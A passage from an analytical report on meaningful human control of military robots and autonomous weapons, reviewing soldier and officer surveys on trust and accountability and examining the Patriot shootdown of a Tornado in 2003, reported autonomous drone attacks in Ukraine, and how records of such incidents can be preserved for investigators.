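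The best evidence about an unarmed robot comes from *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. It examined how to keep people in control of a dog-shaped robot with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. The researchers gave the robot the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. It could navigate and recognise images without constant supervision, but could not handle unexpected situations as well as a person.

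They define meaningful human control more strictly than many writers do. Their definition requires people to make every decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy, and to have enough time and information to do so. The machine may only carry out these decisions.

The scenario takes place in a fictional country where separatists are fighting the government. A block of flats has exploded, either by accident or in a terrorist attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second explosion. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. The researchers varied the conditions, so that a robot might be out of the soldiers' sight, searching a house, helping to decide which victims to treat first, or cut off from the network.

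Eight soldiers walked through the scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality. Several thought human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robot's activities, because this would add to their workload. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it difficult to tell whether a robot they could see was hostile.

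A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop based on value-sensitive design, a method for identifying what users care about before engineers decide how a machine will work. The researchers took them through the scenario again, asked what was important to them, and had them discuss which values should take priority when they conflicted. The soldiers labelled the values themselves, and the researchers arranged these on a map with separate layers for the mission, the robot, and how people and robots work together.

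The soldiers named justice, peace, and the safety and health of both civilians and troops as values for the mission. One thought that soldiers who wanted to avoid all risk to themselves should have stayed at home. Another would always put care before speed. They wanted the robot to be effective, accurate, reliable and transparent. They thought it should only assist, that people should remain responsible, and that human judgement was still critical when deciding which victims to treat first.

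The soldiers thought trust would grow slowly and could disappear quickly. They highly valued training, both to teach people the robot's abilities and to let the robot learn about its human teammates. Some of this learning would have to happen on real missions, so they expected briefings before and after each mission to be very important.

Van Diggelen and colleagues drew several requirements from the soldiers' comments:

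- Control should not require so many messages that it overloads the soldiers.
- Soldiers should know where each robot is and what it is doing.
- Robots should stay near people, because an unarmed robot cannot arrest anyone, and an enemy who sees it will expect more troops to follow.
- Armies should not use robots on missions that require silence, since the machines may still be too noisy in eight years.
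- Robots should be able to work out when and how to carry out instructions that people have planned in advance, including instructions for what to do if something goes wrong.

The last requirement is meant to resolve the conflict between control and workload. If soldiers decide beforehand what the robot should do when it meets civilians, they do not have to approve each step. But the participants pointed out that missions seldom go as planned. The squad leader in the invented case could have told the robot to stay out of any compound it could not identify, but only if he had foreseen the problem.

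The third requirement would stop the casualty robot from making its two-kilometre journey alone. That requirement may be sensible for a house search, but it would remove much of the benefit of robotic evacuation, so an army could not apply the whole list to every unarmed robot.

The study had eight participants, so it is better at revealing concerns than at showing how common they are. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that such analyses typically include ethicists and civilian representatives, but only military personnel took part in the workshop. Residents whose homes the robot searched might have raised different concerns.

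### How much autonomy officers would accept

Larger surveys give a better idea of how opinion varies with the degree of autonomy. In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24, for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). Their views matter because this generation will be the first to use autonomous systems systematically, as Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka point out in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (2025).

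The trainees considered joining a team that used robots on a combat mission. Only 3.3 per cent were at all unwilling if a person controlled every function, and 6 per cent if the robot performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. If the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force in a set area, 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing. Support fell further for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, with 13.2 per cent fully willing.

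About 47 per cent of trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with such a weapon (41.9 per cent in the Navy, 48.2 per cent in the Army and 50 per cent in the Air Force). These figures do not support Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that a significant majority would refuse, which Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* repeated. Opponents were a majority only if the undecided count as opponents.

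More experienced officers also preferred some human control. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, so Lushenko could estimate each feature's effect on trust.

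On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was also lower when people operated the technology manually, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Maximum precision raised trust to 0.70. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest number. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, about the same as the difference between shared control and full autonomy.

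Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about Army forces using a technology against an enemy. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he describes the same survey as being about the battlefield, which seems closer to what they were asked to imagine. He also says there that the sample was nearly 100 officers, chosen for convenience and not representative of the US military. In a follow-up, nearly 500 officer trainees at American universities were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly systems that contributed most to the mission. An army that judged a robot's readiness by its youngest officers' trust might therefore accept more mistakes.

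### Whom they would hold to account

Respondents generally wanted a person to remain responsible, but the studies contain little evidence about which person they had in mind. The Dutch soldiers associated accountability with the chain of command and the law. This is a reasonable starting point for the casualty robot, but the chain includes both the squad leader who gave the order and the officers who approved the machine, and it excludes the company that built it.

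Finnish officers gave a similar answer about AI in general. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on the country's General Staff Officer course between 2023 and 2025. They asked whether advanced AI could run limited operations by itself, including giving orders to soldiers. Several officers replied that responsibility for lethal force must always lie with a human, and some cited criminal law. Others suggested that AI might give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. That would make responsibility harder to trace, because the human who set the task might know nothing of the individual orders.

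The Australian trainees seem less concerned about accountability than about losing control. When they rated how much various risks affected their willingness to deploy, 75.5 per cent called loss of human control important, compared with 59.4 per cent for accountability. However, another 13 per cent called loss of control somewhat important and 29.1 per cent said this of accountability, so the same share of trainees, 88.5 per cent, considered each risk at least somewhat important, but fewer felt strongly about accountability.

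The American officers' support for oversight is also ambiguous. Lushenko had expected international rules to appeal to them partly because such rules could spread the blame for civilian casualties. Officers who favoured congressional approval also tended to trust AI more, though the evidence for this was weak. He suggests that approval may help shield commanders when something goes wrong. An officer might therefore want oversight to be accountable or to avoid blame, and researchers cannot tell which from a trust rating.

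These surveys also leave out the people to whom an army may be accountable. Between 83 and 89 per cent of the Australian trainees said that reducing harm to civilians, allies or their own forces was important to their view of autonomous systems, but fewer than 12 per cent said the same of reducing harm to enemy combatants. Sparrow thinks we owe accountability to our enemies too, and soldiers' preferences cannot show whether he is right.

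### Explanations and the other demands

The table compares the conditions on which respondents placed most weight.

| Study | Respondents | What they considered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzacappa and colleagues | Over 130 Soldiers | Mainly armed autonomous systems | Accuracy, explainability, control with an emergency stop |
| Van Diggelen and colleagues | 8 soldiers | Unarmed robotic dog | Reliability, transparency, training, low workload |
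| Galliott and Wyatt | Over 800 Australian trainees | Robots in a combat team | Safety, accuracy, human control |
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior US officers | AI-enabled technology, lethal or not | Few civilian casualties, precision, shared control, regulation |
| Turunen and Keinonen | 134 Finnish officers | AI in command and planning | Testing, proven reliability, understandable operation, human decisions |

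Reliability or accuracy appears in every row of the table, while some form of understanding appears in three. This does not prove that Soldiers care less about explanations, because researchers did not always offer the choice. Explainability was not among Lushenko's nine features, so his officers could not favor a system for it. In the studies where respondents raised understanding, they treated it as one condition among several. Many of the Finnish officers would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if they could understand its operating logic, but they also wanted thorough testing and proof that it worked in practice.

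Soldiers may also hope to understand AI through training instead of explanations. In a paper described by Government Executive, US Marine Corps major Daniel Yurkovich thinks that Marines will mistrust AI if they cannot understand it or train with it every day. He proposes giving each infantry Marine a removable AI device, which the Marine would teach in a video game and then install in a robot. This resembles Wood's idea of a handler, who learns how a machine behaves through long practice. Yurkovich's experiment was inconclusive, so his proposal is promising but unproven.

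The demand for an emergency stop has a practical drawback. Some Soldiers in the Armaments Center survey thought they would have to stay close to an AI system and watch it more carefully, which would leave them less free for other work. Stopping the casualty robot can itself endanger its patient, so the squad leader would need some explanation of the situation to decide whether to press the button.

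### From stated attitudes to conduct

Respondents were mostly judging systems they had never used. Mezzacappa and colleagues admit that some of their questions were hard to understand and did not distinguish semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. They recommend asking Soldiers about specific machines after hands-on experience with them.

In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report on a companion project that collected data from 114 Soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing. One live exercise with armed drones ended after all three drones broke. An armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust the sights and complete a round of practice. After such failures, a Soldier's opinion of a robot may depend more on whether it works than on whether it can explain its actions.

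The project also showed that trust is difficult to measure. Mezzacappa and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions people tend to answer in related ways. The questions did not group as a measure of trust should, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. Some items were confusing or combined two questions in one. This is a reason to be cautious about any single trust score, including those of the War College officers.

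Observing people's choices avoids some of these problems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 experiment in which 236 West Point cadets tried to identify a simulated target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey.

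This is encouraging, because these cadets will become Army officers. But only 44.6 per cent of the cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit, and the volunteers may have been unusually careful or interested in AI. The public sample was also surveyed earlier and came from several countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

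People may also ignore a system that they have strong opinions about. In 2024 experiments described in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference to their choices. The researchers limit this finding to fairly simple scenes in which people trust their own senses. A squad leader who cannot see the farm has only the robot's label and the patrol's report, so the label might influence him much more.

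Attitudes can also change within a few years. Most of the Finnish officers who responded in autumn 2025 wanted to use AI as widely as possible, and many feared that limits would only help an adversary. The Australian survey took place in 2019, before the large-scale use of ground robots in Ukraine, and the same trainees might answer differently as serving officers.

None of these studies reproduced combat. Lushenko notes that his survey left out the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis. A soldier who puts care before speed in a workshop may choose differently when a friend is bleeding on the stretcher, and one who demands an explanation beforehand may send the robot without reading the explanation.

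## Records of autonomous systems used in war

Four cases from the wars in Iraq and Ukraine give some idea of what investigators will find after a machine has killed somebody, which surveys of what soldiers want from a robot cannot show. Three involve weapons, and the fourth involves ground robots that mostly carry supplies and casualties. The cases provide evidence of which records survive, who controls them and whether anyone answers for the result. They do not test explainable systems directly, because the published accounts do not describe any of these machines explaining its actions.

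### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot is a radar-guided system for destroying aircraft and missiles. Its computer had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which reconstructed the error in detail.

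The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards its base and did not answer the challenge. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

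The crew decided to fire after the computer labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had included little about false alarms. The rules of engagement let them fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the board concluded that these rules were too weak to protect a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

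The crew also knew too little about the aircraft around them. The board calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it was operating apart from its headquarters, not that the system made decisions automatically. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. With a wider picture of the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

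The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any challenge during the mission. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted both failures as contributory factors, though it is unclear whether the faulty equipment could have responded in the simpler mode.

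A display that showed the grounds for the label might have helped, because the crew could have seen that the object matched only a general profile and that the battery had checked only one of the two IFF modes. But people trained to trust the system and fire early might not have used that information. Waiting would probably have helped more, because the board thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

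US Central Command, which was in charge of American forces in the region, held its own investigation. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This may well be fair to the crew, but the British findings also concern the people who set the criteria, wrote the rules, planned the training and sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. Neither document names these people, who held the technical, protocol and command roles that St Amant and colleagues distinguished in their supply convoy example.

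The two accounts also stress different causes. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British aircraft's IFF. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. Someone relying only on the American announcement might have repaired the Tornado's IFF without changing the Patriot's criteria.

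Patriots also shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, eleven days after the Tornado, and killed its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The causes may have differed, but the Tornado inquiry took a year, so its explanation came too late to protect other pilots during the invasion.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without a person selecting the targets. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the reported killings to a test in about mid-2024.

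*Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that a military unit launched ten drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

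If this account is right, people chose the area and the time and left the machines to select whom to kill. The order to attack everything they found there would have made no exception for people who were wounded or surrendering, or even for Ukrainian soldiers. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* mentions friendly fire and harm to civilians among the risks of full autonomy.

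There is little evidence of what happened, and nobody has a recording of the attack. The unit sent piloted drones over the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy said the losses included a couple of soldiers and one truck. He was not at the test and did not name the unit.

A later flight could show that soldiers were dead and a truck destroyed, but other weapons may have hit them. It could not show whether the soldiers were fighting, fleeing or surrendering when they died. The reported results also account for only some of the ten drones. The rest may have crashed, missed, or hit something the piloted drones did not find.

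Kokhanovskyy described the test as a single trial that nobody had repeated on a larger scale. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, he said that Ukraine's Defence Ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. The ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test, so it is unclear whether anyone had authorised an exception. An officer from another drone unit said that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

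Kokhanovskyy may have a commercial interest in the subject. His current company, Aero Center, had no part in the test, but it is developing an air-defence system with 64 interceptor drones, in which an operator would give the final command. This does not make his account false. He volunteered that nobody could see what the drones were attacking, which a maker who wanted only good publicity might have left out.

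Some later accounts are more certain than the evidence allows. Small Wars Journal still wrote "if confirmed", but the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the event as the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz was writing that the swarm had killed at least two combatants. None of these accounts cites new evidence from the battlefield. They all rely on one man's second-hand description, so they are not separate confirmations.

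### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence about the Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The victims were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, relying on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. The independent Russian outlet Meduza summarised the newspaper's findings in *NYT* (2026).

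These sources believe that Russian operators sent the drone, a small fixed-wing model called the Molniya, towards that petrol station, and that software on board then selected the exact object to hit, probably a propane tank. The drone instead failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

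The deaths and the explosion are established, but the claim that the machine chose a target is an inference from several pieces of evidence, some much stronger than others.

| Evidence that Ukrainian investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drone by radio during the attack | It may have flown a preset route to a fixed point |
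| A camera and an Nvidia minicomputer | The drone could analyse images on board | Many drones use machine vision only to follow a target that an operator has chosen |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could find its way by comparing them with the ground below | Finding the way does not require choosing a target |
| Code listing types of object | Its developers had trained it to recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks | Which object, if any, it had selected that day |
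| The impact on the wall | It failed to avoid the building | Whether it was already heading for a tank, and whether it had detected the people |

The code is the strongest evidence, because a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need to recognise propane tanks. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas alone would not prove that the drone chose its own target. To establish what the drone did, and not just what its code allowed it to do, investigators would also need its last camera images and the labels it assigned to them. Meduza's summary mentions neither.

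Outsiders have checked only part of the evidence. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones, which had failed to explode and still contained their minicomputers. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the minicomputers were its Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and is also available to students and hobbyists. This confirmation does not identify the software.

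Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Rzeczpospolita reports her judgement as conditional on the findings being confirmed, which seems safer. The technology was still fairly new. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

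An explanation of the drone's targeting might have settled whether it was aiming at a tank. That would help engineers and diplomats understand the weapon, but it would do less to establish who is accountable. If the Ukrainian account is right, somebody in the Russian forces sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, knowing that nobody could call it back. That person, and whoever authorised these flights, should answer for the decision, whichever object the software selected. Meduza's summary includes no Russian account of the attack and does not name anyone who ordered it.

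The crash into the wall also raises the question of who tested the drone's ability to avoid buildings. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia began AI-guided test flights of the Molniya only in May. If so, the operators were testing the system over an inhabited city and could hardly claim that a navigation failure was unforeseeable.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

International Policy Digest describes how Ukrainian ground robots have taken over the transport of supplies and casualties, which soldiers used to do on foot or in ordinary cars. Most of these robots, including armed ones, still have little or no autonomy, so people make most of the decisions that an inquiry would need to examine.

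Most of what is known about failures comes from individual stories. Reporters attributed these failures to terrain and enemy action, as with Gimli in the mud and the failed assault by 28 armed robots, not to a robot misjudging what it had detected. The war has therefore provided little evidence so far about autonomous ground robots' own mistakes, though that may change as armies give the robots more autonomy.

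There is also no public failure rate for the more than 31,000 missions the Defence Ministry counted in October 2026. Even if only one mission in a hundred went wrong, there would have been about 300 failures that month. Some would lose only a load of water, while others could leave a wounded soldier in the open. Outsiders cannot tell how many of each there are, or what any inquiry found.

The available stories are also a poor sample. A unit has good reasons to publicise a dramatic rescue and few to publicise the death of a casualty on a stalled robot. The enemy may film robots it destroys but has no reason to film those that arrive. Footage from either side can show that an event happened, but not how often such events happen.

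### Jamming and destruction

Jamming can delay a robot's explanation until after it has acted, and designers can make an explanation impossible, as Kokhanovskyy says they did with the ten drones. The Patriot crew lacked the equipment to receive information available elsewhere that might have corrected the computer's label. A robot with the same poor connection could show its reasoning perfectly to a commander who has no better information than the robot.

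Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that, once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch remains relevant to their liability. He also thinks nobody can then verify what the drone detected or attacked. The second claim is too pessimistic as a general rule, because Ukrainian investigators recovered readable code and images from Russian drones. But it fits the test near Bakhmut, where each drone carried any record of its choices on board and probably destroyed it on impact.

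Armies could preserve more information by keeping records at the launch site. Before a drone leaves, its unit could save the software version, the list of targets, the map, the search area and the name of the person who approved the flight. This record would survive even if the enemy jammed the drone or blew it up. Engineers could also run the saved software on images like those the drone would have seen to find out what it tends to attack.

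The board in the Tornado inquiry examined what the Patriot's computer had been programmed to look for and found that the criteria were too broad. An investigator could discover in the same way that a drone's target list did not distinguish between military and civilian fuel tanks. But the launch record would not contain the drone's last images, so it could not show whether people were in view.

Investigators get better evidence from weapons that fail to explode, such as the two drones shown to the New York Times. This evidence can mislead them if the failed drones differ from the others, for example because they belong to an earlier batch with different software. Finding a minicomputer in one Molniya therefore does not prove that every Molniya in the attack carried the same code.

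Robots that return from a mission are much easier to investigate. A casualty robot is built to survive, so an onboard event recorder can preserve the camera images, labels and route calculations that an exploding drone destroys. Engineers can inspect its sensors for mud or damage and drive it along the same route again. There are often witnesses too, such as the medic who loaded the casualty and the person who received him. If the robot in the invented case gets through the farmyard, an investigator can compare its "unoccupied" label with the casualty's and the family's accounts.

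Robots that return from missions also accumulate records over many journeys. One drone flight may leave a single piece of wreckage, but records from a carrier's twenty journeys can show that it often mistakes farms for empty buildings. The army can correct this error before anyone is hurt if somebody checks the records of journeys that ended well.

These advantages disappear if the robot is destroyed or captured on the way, and they can also be lost at the base. A squad that needs its carrier again the same night may clear the memory to make room, or install new software that changes how the robot behaves. After an accident, somebody should copy the data and the old software before the robot is used again.

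### Who holds the evidence

Investigators may be unable to obtain evidence even when it survives. The Tornado inquiry had unusually good access to evidence, including the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and it praised the US Army's cooperation. Even so, the *Twenty-First Report* of the Public Accounts Committee, the British parliamentary committee that examines public spending, attributes part of the delay to difficulty in obtaining American technical data in a format that British systems could use. The inquiry also had to wait for a study of the Tornado's IFF.

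Although the British could reconstruct the accident, they had no authority to make the US Army change the Patriot. The board recommended, among other things, that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did after their own report. Even close allies needed a year and a good deal of goodwill to agree on what happened, so an investigator who depends on an enemy for information can expect to learn much less.

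In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukraine holds the wreckage, while Russia presumably holds the launch orders, the test results and the names of the people involved, and has an interest in saying nothing. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia uses dangerous weapons against civilians. This doesn't justify dismissing its findings, but it is a reason to want independent experts to examine the fatal drone's module as well as the two that the reporters saw.

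Captured machines also have military value. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes the Ukrainian specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov examining an intercepted Russian drone that could find and attack targets by itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders now prop plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. An army whose enemy can learn from its captured drones will want to encrypt later ones or have them erase their memory. Either measure would deprive investigators of the kind of evidence on which the Zaporizhzhia investigation depended.

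A partial solution would be to encrypt the robot's data and keep the key at home. An enemy who captured the robot could not read the data, but the army that owned it could still decode any memory its soldiers recovered. The army would then have sole control of the evidence, so the family of a civilian who died would depend on the army that sent the robot to disclose it.

Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* proposes international rules that include incident reporting, forensic capabilities and authority to investigate after an attack. Investigators could then ask for launch records as well as wreckage. Neither side is likely to share its records during a war, so the rules would work best if they also required armies to preserve those records until someone could compel their release.

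The same problem exists within a single army when an unarmed robot goes wrong. The unit that sent the casualty robot may have the robot, its memory and the only people who can read it. The squad leader, the supplier and the headquarters that bought the robot may also each prefer a different explanation, so an inspector from outside the unit should receive a copy of the memory at once.
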